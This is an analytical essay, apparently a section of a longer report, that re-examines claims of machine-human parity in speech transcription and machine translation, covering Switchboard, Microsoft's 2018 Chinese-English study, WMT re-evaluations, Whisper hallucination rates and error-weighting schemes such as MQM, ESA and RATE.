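Judged against the people who actually transcribed the Switchboard test, the possible dates for machines matching humans all fall within ten months, compared with nine years of defensible dates in chess. The range is narrow because the human figures were close together and the machines were improving quickly. On CallHome, the human figures were 4.5 points apart, and machines took more than four years to cover that distance. Using the old 4% figure for Switchboard gives no date under the official scoring, even though machines had by then beaten every professional either company had measured on that part of the test.

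The 2021 results also have weaknesses, which Tüske and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the Switchboard speakers appear in the training data, and the team had adjusted some of the system's settings on the test calls. On calls from three other NIST evaluations, the same system had higher error rates than IBM's figures for people. Its error rate was 6.3% on the 2002 calls, compared with 6.0% for people, and 5.2% on the 2004 calls, compared with 4.7%. On the two parts of the 2003 test, its error rates were 7.2% and 5.9%, compared with an overall human figure of 4.5%. It could reasonably be said that by May 2021 machines had not yet matched careful transcribers on telephone calls in general, rather than on one famous set of them.

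### A second look at Switchboard in 2022

With error rates this low, mistakes in the reference transcript start to matter. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a professional linguist listen to the calls again and correct the Switchboard reference. They also changed several scoring rules. The official procedure had expanded every contraction in the reference, turning "I'm" into "I am", so a program could get two words wrong by mishearing one. These changes lowered the measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system from 4.3% to 2.3%.

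By early 2022, Faria and colleagues had also bought new human transcripts from commercial services and tested several speech recognition products. The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, so it ignores words the transcriber left out.

| Transcript | WER | Precision | Price per minute of call |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 2021 research system | 2.30% | 98.1% | Not on sale |
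| TranscribeMe (people, word-for-word service) | 4.33% | 97.5% | $2.75 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4.50% | 96.4% | $0.033 |
| Rev.com (people) | 4.84% | 97.3% | $1.25 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 5.01% | 96.1% | $0.048 |
| Google Cloud | 6.42% | 95.3% | $0.072 |

The research system made about half as many errors as the better human service. The gap of about 2 points, or more than 400 words, is a far stronger result than Microsoft's 21 words in 2016. The linguist could consult the human services' transcripts while correcting the reference, but not the machines', which if anything would have helped the human services. However, the research system was given the start and end of each utterance, which would not happen in ordinary use, and it still had the advantage of familiar speakers. The comparison also leaves out Appen's carefully briefed transcribers, who might well have done better than the commercial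 services.

Whether commercial products matched people depends on the metric. By word error rate, Microsoft's product was slightly better than Rev.com's transcribers, at less than 3% of the price. By precision, Rev.com's transcribers were better than all the commercial products. People tend to leave out stammers and repeated words, and these omissions raise word error rate but don't lower precision. Two other human services, which did not label the speakers, had error rates of about 12% and 13%, yet their precision was within 0.1 points of Rev.com's. The missing words would matter to a linguist who studies hesitation, but perhaps not to a customer who only wants a readable record.

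### Newer systems

Later research has mostly moved on to harder recordings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) treats it as well known that machines equal or beat people on several widely used tests, but finds that conversations recorded by a distant microphone, with people talking over one another, remain very difficult. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (July 2026) tested 40 systems and found that those best at transcribing people reading aloud were often not the best at transcribing natural conversation. Its ten leading systems had error rates of about 3 to 4% on speech with background music and 12 to 20% on speech with background noise. A new claim of parity would therefore have to specify the kind of recording.

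Companies still compare machines with general estimates of human accuracy. AssemblyAI, which sells speech recognition, announced in 2026 that one of its models was the only one inside a "Human Parity Zone" on another firm's benchmark. The zone is based on an assumed error rate of 2 to 4% for professional transcribers under optimal conditions. Nobody measured that range by having people transcribe the benchmark's own audio, so it has the same basic weakness as the 4% figure from 1997.

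Direct comparisons of machines with people are scarce, as *A comparative assessment of AI and manual transcription quality in health data* points out. The comparison by Faria and colleagues seems to be the latest for the NIST telephone calls. The closest recent evidence comes from American religious radio, where the speech is mostly clear and planned. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared an automatic system's output with human transcripts of 600 clips, about nine hours of audio. A second person also transcribed 100 of the clips. The machine differed from the human reference on 5.14% of words, while the two people differed from each other on 2.57%.

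The paper calls this gap modest, but it is probably larger than it looks. When two people disagree, either may be wrong. If they are equally accurate and rarely make the same mistake, each has an error rate of about 1.3%. Mistakes in the reference transcript therefore also account for about 1.3 points of the machine's 5.14%. That leaves the machine with a true error rate of about 3.9% on this material in 2026, three times the human rate.

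## Did machine translation match professional translators in 2018?

In March 2018, Microsoft's researchers claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached parity with professional translators. They relied on raters' scores, not on overlap with a reference translation, because they expected careful translators of a news article to differ in their wording much more than careful transcribers of a telephone call. Other researchers soon retested the same translations. They changed who did the rating, how much of each article the raters saw, which texts counted and which human translation the system had to match. Most of these changes made the results less favorable to the system.

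### Microsoft's test

The test used 2,001 Chinese news sentences from WMT 2017. WMT had published an English reference translation for them, but Microsoft considered it faulty and paid a translation vendor for two new ones. The vendor's translators wrote one from scratch and produced the other by editing Google Translate's output.

The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence at a time with an English translation, without the rest of the article, and used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, and standardised each worker's scores so that harsh and lenient raters counted equally.

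| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Vendor translation, from scratch | 68.5 |
| Vendor translation, post-edited from Google Translate | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 |
| Original WMT reference | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the top two was not statistically significant, so it counted as parity under Microsoft's definition. The system also scored significantly higher than the original WMT reference, and on this basis the paper says that it beat non-professional translators. Sogou's 2017 system was already statistically tied with that reference, so anyone who took the reference as the human baseline could have declared parity that year.

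Even the tie with the vendor's translators is less solid than it appears in the table. The averages come from three rounds in which largely the same workers rated the same sentences. Microsoft ran three more rounds on other sentences, and in each one the vendor translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems. None of these differences was individually significant, and Microsoft chose not to pool the rounds because that might have distorted the standardised scores. A rough calculation that pools them and treats every score as independent puts the vendor translation ahead of the best system by about two standard errors, which is close to the usual threshold for significance.

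### Professional translators as raters

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Antonio Toral and colleagues tested whether crowd workers were too lenient. They recruited two professional translators and three bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications. Taking a sentence at a time, each rater ranked the translations from Microsoft's vendor, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. Raters could also see the sentences before and after it in the Chinese text. A method called TrueSkill then converted the rankings into a score for each translation, much as Elo converts game results into ratings. The table covers the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese.

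| Translation | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor translation | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft's system | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |

The professionals put the vendor translation 1.05 points ahead of the system, while the non-experts put it only 0.38 points ahead, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.254 compared with 0.13 for the non-experts. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

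The non-experts' gap between the vendor translation and Microsoft's system was only 37% as large as the professionals', while their gap between the system and Google Translate was 69% as large. Careless or random ranking alone should have shrunk both gaps by a similar proportion. The uneven shrinkage suggests that the non-experts could tell a good system from a mediocre one but had trouble telling a good system from a professional translator.

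Five people are too few to settle the matter, and the two groups differed in more than professional training. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker, who may have noticed awkward English more easily. The difference in agreement also shrinks, to 0.265 against 0.196, if one includes all the articles and excludes a non-expert who stopped early. An earlier project on 11 languages, which Toral and colleagues cite, provides stronger support. Crowd workers in that project gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and corrected very little when asked to post-edit them.

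### Whole articles instead of sentences

Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, and its raters judged each sentence separately, so they could not notice if the system translated a name differently in the next sentence. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested how much this mattered in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They hired professional translators with an average of almost 14 years' experience and showed them Microsoft's output beside the vendor translation, sometimes as isolated sentences and sometimes as whole articles. All the articles were originally in Chinese. Four translators saw the Chinese and chose the more accurate version, and four others chose the better English without seeing the original.

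| What the raters judged | Preferred the system | No preference | Preferred the vendor translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, isolated sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, isolated sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When raters judged accuracy, the system's lead on isolated sentences was within the range of chance, while the vendor translation's lead on whole articles was significant. The two conditions still need a direct comparison, because one result can be significant and another not even when they hardly differ. Excluding ties, raters chose the vendor translation in 45.5% of cases on sentences and 58.4% on articles. That difference is about two and a half standard errors if each judgement is independent, so context probably did affect the raters' choices.

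In one article, the vendor consistently translated an app's name as "WeChat Move the Car", while the system translated it as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences. In another, a "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in Hong Kong became a "2016 Python Cultural Festival" one sentence later. A rater who saw only the later sentence, and could not read Chinese, would have had little reason to suspect that the name was wrong.

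The vendor translation had a significant lead in fluency even on isolated sentences. This surprised the researchers, because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural machine translation, the method Microsoft used. They suggest that the accuracy raters, most of whom were native Chinese speakers, may have been more tolerant of English that followed the Chinese closely. Microsoft had asked its own raters only about accuracy.

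### Chinese that began as English

Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English. To save money, WMT used to translate a set of English articles into Chinese and a set of Chinese articles into English, and then use all the pairs to test both directions. So for half the test, Microsoft's system and its translation vendor were both turning translated Chinese back into English.

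Translated text tends to be simpler than original text. In samples of equal length, the original Chinese had 13% more distinct words than the translated Chinese. The translated Chinese also contained many grammatical errors, and human translators didn't always handle them well. WMT's translator put the English headline "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles) into clumsy Chinese. Microsoft's vendor translated this back into English as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", while the system wrote "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professional raters preferred the system's version.

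When Toral and colleagues split their rankings by original language, the vendor translation scored significantly higher than the system on sentences from Chinese articles (1.939 to 1.199). On sentences from English articles, the system scored higher (1.059 to 0.772), but the difference was not significant.

They then reanalyzed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. On sentences originally in Chinese, the workers had rated the vendor translation about 5 points out of 100 higher than the system. This lead narrowly missed significance in a statistical model of all the sentences (p = 0.06), but it was significant in a model of the Chinese originals alone. The lead disappeared on sentences originally in English.

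This is the most damaging result for Microsoft's claim, because the raters, the sentence-by-sentence scoring and the human translation all stayed the same. It partly conflicts with the results from Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, whose professionals slightly preferred the system on isolated sentences from Chinese articles. But they made only 208 judgements in that condition, whereas Microsoft collected at least 2,520 scores for each translation. The smaller study could easily have missed a modest difference.

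### A second human translation

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) combined these experiments in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* and added another. They bought a new professional translation of the Chinese articles from a different vendor, which had a native English speaker check the text and edited it heavily for fluency. Professional translators then compared this translation with the output of Microsoft's system and with the original vendor's translation. The table shows which they preferred for accuracy, along with the earlier results.

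| Comparison | Isolated sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| System v. vendor translation | 49.5% to 41.4% | 37.0% to 52.0% |
| System v. edited translation | 34.6% to 46.6% | 41.0% to 50.0% |
| Vendor translation v. edited translation | 56.7% to 32.7% | 64.0% to 27.0% |

When raters compared whole articles for accuracy, they showed no significant preference between the system and the edited translation. Under Microsoft's definition, the system had therefore reached parity in accuracy with one professional translation of these articles but not with the other. But for fluency, raters preferred the edited translation to the system by 61% to 18%.

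When raters judged isolated sentences, they preferred the system to the vendor translation, the vendor translation to the edited one, and the edited one to the system. This looks like the circle in Go, where amateurs beat a program that beats KataGo, but the system's lead over the vendor translation may be due to chance. The paper also treats the edited translation's lead over the system as not significant. However, its percentages imply 194 judgements against 144, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

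A bilingual co-author marked the errors in 150 sentences without knowing who had translated them. The error count helps explain why the edited translation did poorly on accuracy. The editing had made the English smoother partly by leaving things out.

| Sentences out of 150 with… | Vendor translation | Edited translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
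| An incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Words in the wrong order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

Error counts also depend on who does the counting. Microsoft had already marked errors in 500 sentences from the same system, using almost the same categories. It found incorrect words in 7.6% of them, against 57% in the later count, and errors of any kind in at most 26%, against 79%. Microsoft's sample was probably somewhat easier, since it drew on the whole test, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference in incorrect words, so the two markers must have applied very different standards.

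### Correcting a bias or raising the standard?

Läubli and colleagues recommend that tests of parity use professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, test fluency as well as accuracy, avoid heavily editing the human translation for fluency, and use texts originally written in the source language. In their experiments, each of these changes made Microsoft's claim harder to sustain. Some of the changes remove a measurement error, while others raise the standard the machine has to meet.

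Using texts originally written in Chinese corrects a bias. Microsoft's claim was about translating Chinese news, and a clumsy Chinese translation of a headline about Los Angeles property is a poor test of that claim.

Showing raters whole documents also corrects a bias, at least for news, because people read news as whole articles. The python festival is a mistake even if a rater who sees only shuffled sentences can't notice it. Someone translating isolated product labels could reasonably ignore this recommendation.

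It is harder to say whether using professional raters makes the measurement more accurate or raises the standard. It makes the measurement more accurate if professionals catch wrong words that would mislead a reader and that non-experts overlook. It raises the standard if they object to the loss of nuances that no reader would miss. Their higher agreement can't settle this, since they may agree partly because they learned the same conventions.

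Testing fluency as well as accuracy is sensible because readers care about style, but a system could match people in accuracy years before it matched them in fluency. The date it matched humans would then depend on which was measured. Fluency raters who can't see the source may also reward a smooth sentence that has the wrong meaning.

The advice against heavy editing affects which professionals the machine has to match. Läubli and colleagues note that translation companies typically revise their work for fluency, so edited translations may well be closer to ordinary commercial practice. Excluding them sets a stricter standard for accuracy, much as IBM did by briefing its transcribers carefully and using the best of them.

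Applying the two recommendations that clearly correct a bias is enough to reject Microsoft's claim as stated. On original Chinese news, Microsoft's system was less accurate than the translators from the vendor it hired, even according to its own crowd workers. Whether the system matched the more heavily edited professional translation in accuracy is unresolved, because 200 judgements could miss a real difference. Showing that two translations are equally good takes a test designed for that purpose, and *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham et al., 2019) warns that claims of parity may rest on missed differences.

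Results for a Czech system provide a larger check on the effect of these corrections. At WMT 2018, raters scored a system from Charles University in Prague significantly higher than the human translation from English into Czech, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019 WMT used only original texts and showed sentences in order, and the same system scored significantly lower than the human translation. WMT still didn't use professional translators as raters, so a change in the raters' expertise can't explain the reversal. But the articles and human translations were new, which may explain part of it. Läubli and colleagues calculate that the human lead in 2019 was 11–22% when raters scored isolated sentences, 24% when they scored sentences in order, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

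### "Superhuman" German in 2019

Despite the stricter procedure, WMT 2019 produced new claims of parity. Facebook AI announced that the organisers had declared its English-to-German translations "superhuman" because raters preferred them to translations by human experts. Its systems also appeared to have reached parity from German into English and from English into Russian.

The new procedure fixed the problem of translated source texts but only partly fixed the problem of context. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the raters scored sentences in order but saw only one at a time. The raters were crowd workers and machine translation researchers. The organisers discarded more than half of the crowd workers' judgements because they came from workers who failed the quality checks. The organisers also collected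 scores for whole documents, but concluded that they had too few to support a claim of parity.

Toral tested the three claims again in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity*, using the first 20 articles for each direction. This time the raters could consult the whole source article and saw the competing translations side by side. For English to German, two translators preferred the human version by 36.9% to 34.9%, and three non-translators preferred the system by 42.3% to 36.7%. Neither difference was significant, though the non-translators' preference came close (p = 0.06). Toral therefore accepted the claim of parity for English to German but rejected the claim of superhuman performance. He rejected the Russian claim altogether.

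The table shows each rater's preferences for German to English, where the claim of parity held only against the worse human translation. "Reference" is the human translation that WMT used for scoring, and "alternative" is the other one.

| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System v. reference | 40% to 39% | 46% to 42% | 59% to 22% |
| System v. alternative | 34% to 46% | 35% to 57% | 66% to 19% |
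| Reference v. alternative | 35% to 49% | 37% to 56% | 40% to 30% |

The translators thought the alternative human translation was best and saw little difference between the reference human translation and the system's. The non-translator ranked the system first, the reference second and the alternative last, so by this one person's judgement the system was superhuman. One non-translator can't represent everyone without training, but the case shows that changing the rater can change which human translation looks better, as well as how the machine compares with it.

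WMT's scoring was further biased in this direction because its raters compared the system and the alternative with the reference, not with the German. The system's wording was much closer to the reference than the alternative's was (BLEU scores of 35.9 and 21.9). Raters who rewarded similarity to the reference would have favoured the system even if the alternative was the better translation. Toral let his raters compare all three translations directly with the German, which removes this bias without holding the system to a higher standard.

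The claim of parity from English into German held up, but Toral suspected the human translation wasn't as good as it could have been. After the experiment, three of his eight translators said the versions they had seen were all of similar quality and not very good. One thought they all came from machines. WMT's instructions may be partly to blame. WMT told translators to work as literally as possible while keeping the text fluent, and not to merge sentences. Professionals who follow such rules lose some of the freedom that distinguishes their work from a machine's.

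### Readers of novels in 2026

Systems have improved greatly since 2019, and the best now work with whole documents. Literary translation is a harder test than news because style matters more. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine translations by two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One model drafted the English in sections, both reviewed it, and the draft went through several rounds of revision.

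The judges were 15 avid readers with no access to the original novels. Each read about 30 pages of a book in both versions, without being told which was which, and said which they would rather continue reading. A day or more later, they compared the same pages again in passages of about 300 words.

Raters preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons (68%), a significant majority, and in 19 of 30 full-excerpt comparisons (63%), which was not significant. The two percentages are nearly the same, but 30 comparisons are too few to establish a preference of that size, so the excerpt result doesn't show that the difference disappears when people read at length. Judging whole documents lets raters notice more, but its main practical drawback is that each rater produces far fewer judgements.

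In the studies of 2018 and 2019, people without translation training tended to rate machine translation more favorably than professional translators did. The readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study also lacked this training, yet they preferred the human versions to the output of much stronger systems. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because these readers were reading novels for style and immersion and couldn't check accuracy. The study also doesn't show whether the gap between expert and lay opinion has narrowed, because it didn't include professional translators as judges. That gap remains a concern for other material. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), on the translation of internet memes, cites evidence that experts who mark errors in context rank translation systems quite differently from crowd workers.

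The readers often liked the machine versions too. After reading an excerpt, they were moderately or strongly willing to continue in 54% of cases for the machine translation and 66% for the human one. When asked after reading both which was which, they guessed correctly 17 times out of 30, barely better than chance. So machines had nearly passed one possible test of parity, that readers can't identify the machine translation, but clearly failed another, that readers like it as much as the human one.

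Readers tended to prefer whichever version they believed a person had written, so their guesses also seem to have influenced their choices. The guesses were wrong so often that this can't have helped the human translations much, but it could easily help them in a study that told readers who had translated each version. In contrast to the readers' choices, every automatic metric that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including AI models acting as judges, scored the machine translations higher. A researcher who relied on those metrics would have concluded that machines had already overtaken the published translators.

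## Can errors of different kinds be added up into one score?

A reader who prefers one translation to another has weighed the faults of both, usually without saying how. A metric has to weigh them by a fixed rule. Word error rate uses a very simple rule, counting every wrong word as one error.

Suppose a witness says "uh I did not sign it". One transcript drops "uh" and another drops "not". The formula gives both an error rate of one in six, or 17%, although the second transcript turns a denial into an admission. The official scoring of the NIST telephone calls doesn't penalize a transcriber for leaving out hesitations, but it still counts a missing "not" the same as a missing "the".

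Equal weights do little harm if people and machines make the same kinds of errors in the same proportions, since any other weights would then produce the same ranking. Stolcke and Droppo found that this was mostly true of Microsoft's system and the vendor's transcribers. Both made most of their errors on the same short words. On CallHome, both dropped "I" more often than any other word, and the machine wrote "is" for "was" 12 times, while the transcribers did so 10 times. Speakers who were hard for the machine also tended to be hard for the transcribers.

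The one clear exception was the machine's tendency to mistake a hesitation ("uh") for an acknowledgement ("uh-huh"). On CallHome it did so 45 times and people 5 times, compared with 29 and 4 on Switchboard. A speaker says "uh" to keep talking and "uh-huh" to let the other person continue, and in a police interview a false "uh-huh" could be read as a yes. Still, this confusion made up only about 2% of the machine's errors on each part of the test.

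Stolcke and Droppo also asked visitors at a 2017 speech-processing conference to guess which of two transcripts a person had written. The visitors saw both next to the reference, with the differences highlighted, and knew about the hesitation problem. They were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. With that many trials, their true success rate was very unlikely to be above 58%. However, the test didn't measure which errors they considered worse.

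### Words that nobody said

Many newer systems make a kind of error that careful transcribers rarely make. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has a component that works like a language model, predicting plausible text from the sound and the words so far. When the sound is faint or absent, it may still write a fluent sentence, an error researchers call hallucination.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. The researchers found invented text in 1.4% of the recordings, but the true rate was probably higher because they searched only passages that Whisper transcribed differently in two runs. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and the transcript added an instruction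 to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for instance because they described violence or gave the speaker a nonexistent illness.

A problem of this size barely changes the word error rate. The recordings contained about 14 words on average, so if each invention adds ten words, inventions in 1.4% of recordings raise the error rate by about one percentage point. A system can offset that by transcribing common words such as "and" and "the" slightly more accurately.

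By December 2023, after OpenAI updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings that had caused inventions still did. Koenecke and colleagues also ran those recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected the recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test was unlikely to reveal where the other services failed.

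Later work found the problem in many systems, at rates that vary widely with the recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) used standard test sets, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) included CallHome, and *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) used noise without speech. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people listen to company earnings calls and mark any words in the transcripts that matched nothing in the audio. Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper on inputs that included the faint background sound of an empty room.

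| Material | Systems | Share with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English test sets | Four, including a version of Qwen3-ASR | 0.014% each | *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* |
| CallHome telephone calls | Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral | Up to 20% | *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* |
| Difficult clips from earnings calls | Seven, mostly from OpenAI and Nvidia | 21–44% | Barański and colleagues |
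| Noise without speech | Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR | 25–29% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Background sound of an empty room | Whisper large-v3 | 62% | Zolkepli |

None of these rates reflects everyday use. Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the seven systems disagreed, and few customers need recordings without speech transcribed. Even so, systems from the Qwen3-ASR family have both the lowest and the highest rates, with a rate about 1,800 times higher on pure noise than on the standard test sets.

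Word error rate cannot measure the words a system invents for silent audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out that the metric needs a reference with words in it. If the correct transcript is blank, the formula divides by zero. The version of Whisper that produced words for 62% of the empty-room clips had an error rate of just 3.5% on clearly read English.

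The two measures can also rank systems differently. In the earnings calls, Whisper large-v3 had the lowest word error rate of the seven systems, at 31%, and invented text in 23.8% of clips. CrisperWhisper, a modified version of an older Whisper model, had a higher word error rate, at 41%, but invented text less often, in 21.4% of clips. The inventions also varied in importance. Many were fillers such as "okay" or "thank you", but a language model that Barański and colleagues used as a judge rated more than a quarter of each system's inventions as severe, meaning they altered or contradicted what the speaker had said.

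Reducing one kind of error may increase another. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. The model produced text for only 17% of the empty-room clips. But when somebody actually spoke one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, it transcribed the phrase only 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. Choosing between the two systems requires deciding how many lost phrases are as bad as one invented sentence.

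The trade-off is avoidable. Zolkepli retrained Whisper on silence and on the same phrases spoken aloud, and the best version produced words for 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. A person would presumably write nothing for any of the empty-room clips, so a machine can match people on word error rate years before it matches them at recognising that nobody has spoken.

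### Setting a price for each error

Translation researchers have tried to give errors explicit weights. In the best-known scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained raters mark every error in a translation and label its type and severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that WMT's researchers later adopted. A major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A purely subjective objection adds nothing, and a passage too garbled to mark up adds 25. Lower totals are better.

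The weight for major errors matters most. The MQM standard recommended 10. Freitag and colleagues kept minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and chose 5 because it best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling systems apart. Those are sensible reasons for a research tool, but they don't show that readers would accept up to five clumsy phrases to avoid one wrong fact.

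One translation of a medicine leaflet might read well but say to take the tablets twice a week instead of twice a day, which is a major error. Another might get the dose right but contain four awkward phrases, all minor errors.

| Weight of a major error | First translation | Second translation | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | First |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Second |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | Second |

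The first translation wins if the weight is below 4 and loses if it is above 4. Almost everybody would want a high weight for a medicine leaflet, but in a humorous advertisement one wrong detail may do less damage than four clumsy phrases.

If one side is better on every kind of error, the choice of weights can't change which side comes out ahead. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark up human and machine translations from WMT 2020. From Chinese into English, the better human translation lost 2.71 points per segment (usually a sentence or a short passage) to major errors and 0.74 to minor ones, while the best system lost 4.26 and 0.79. Because the human translation did better on both, changing the weight of major errors could not have put the machine ahead. The same was true from English into German, where even the weakest of three human versions had fewer major and minor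 errors than any system.

MQM is slow and needs specially trained raters. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a simpler scheme, ESA, in which bilingual speakers or translators mark each error as minor or major and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. The scheme could have used an MQM-style formula,

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

but Kocmi and colleagues preferred the rater's own score for two reasons. The formula penalises length, so a passage with two major errors gets −10, while the same passage printed twice gets −20. It can also count one mistake several times. In their example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words but still gave the sentence 70. Another rating in their examples also has two marked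 words, but there the translation had turned collards into cabbages and chard into lard, and the score was 17.

Letting raters choose the score allows for such cases, but each rater still applies weights, which may differ from other raters' and which nobody can inspect.

Raters also differ in how many errors they find. Kocmi and colleagues hired experienced MQM raters to re-mark English-to-German translations from WMT 2023. The new raters found 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's raters had found 3.37, although both groups classed about a third of their errors as major. The two groups still ranked 95% of pairs of translations in the same order. Strict and lenient raters tend to agree on which translation is better when the difference in quality is clear, but good human translations are harder to compare with the best machine translations because the differences are much smaller.

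### One human translation, six ranks

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result can then vary. It compares three sets of ratings for a human translation from English into Russian and the output of the seven top-rated systems at WMT 2024, covering 497 segments of news, fiction, social media and speech. The first set came from WMT, which had used ESA. The second came from new in-house raters, native Russian speakers with advanced English, who also used ESA. The third came from 13 professional translators, who used a new scheme called RATE.

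In RATE, a rater labels each error by type, grades its severity from 1 to 5, and then scores accuracy and fluency separately. To compare the schemes, Popov and colleagues calculated two overall scores from each set of ratings. The first is a score out of 100, for which they averaged RATE's accuracy and fluency scores. The second is a weighted error count, with the usual 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

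| Raters | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Human translation's rank by score out of 100 | Human translation's rank by weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 3rd of 8 | 1st of 8 |
| In-house | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 | 3rd of 8 | 4th of 8 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 | 1st of 8 | 3rd of 8 |

Some of these ranks depend on tiny differences. The professionals' scores put the human translation first, 0.07 points out of 100 ahead of a system called Dubformer. The in-house raters' error count put it fourth, 0.08 points behind Yandex's system. When two more in-house raters marked every segment, the human translation came third on both measures. WMT's scores out of 100 showed no significant difference among seven of the eight translations. The six ranks in the table therefore don't firmly contradict one another, but a researcher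 could easily have reported that the human translation was the best of the eight, or that three machines had beaten it.

The professionals' ratings also show that arithmetic alone can change the rank. The human translation comes first if one averages their accuracy and fluency scores, second if one adds up the severity grades of the errors they marked, and third if one converts those grades into major and minor errors. The conversion treats grades 2 and 3 as minor and grades 4 and 5 as major, so a grade 4 error counts five times as much as a grade 3 error, compared with only a third more in the plain sum. On the plain sum, the paper finds no significant difference among the top three.

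The time raters spent may matter more than the formulas. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each translated segment, while the professionals spent about 11 times as long and marked about seven times as many errors. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters found, but WMT's raters marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. This suggests that the quick raters mostly overlooked errors.

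Raters who take more time still disagree about what to mark as an error, though. The professionals' marks covered 65% of what the in-house raters had marked, and two in-house raters looking at the same segment overlapped by only 59%, so some of the extra marks may be matters of taste. The study also can't separate the effects of time, expertise and the rating form, because the professionals differed from WMT's raters in all three. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would have the same people use every scheme, which they couldn't afford.

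They mainly conclude that the best machines may now be more accurate than human translators but still less fluent. The professionals' scores for five of the eight translations show the basis for this conclusion.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 |

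Only Dubformer and Claude 3.5 were ahead of the human translation in accuracy. The other five systems, including the three not shown here, trailed it on both dimensions.

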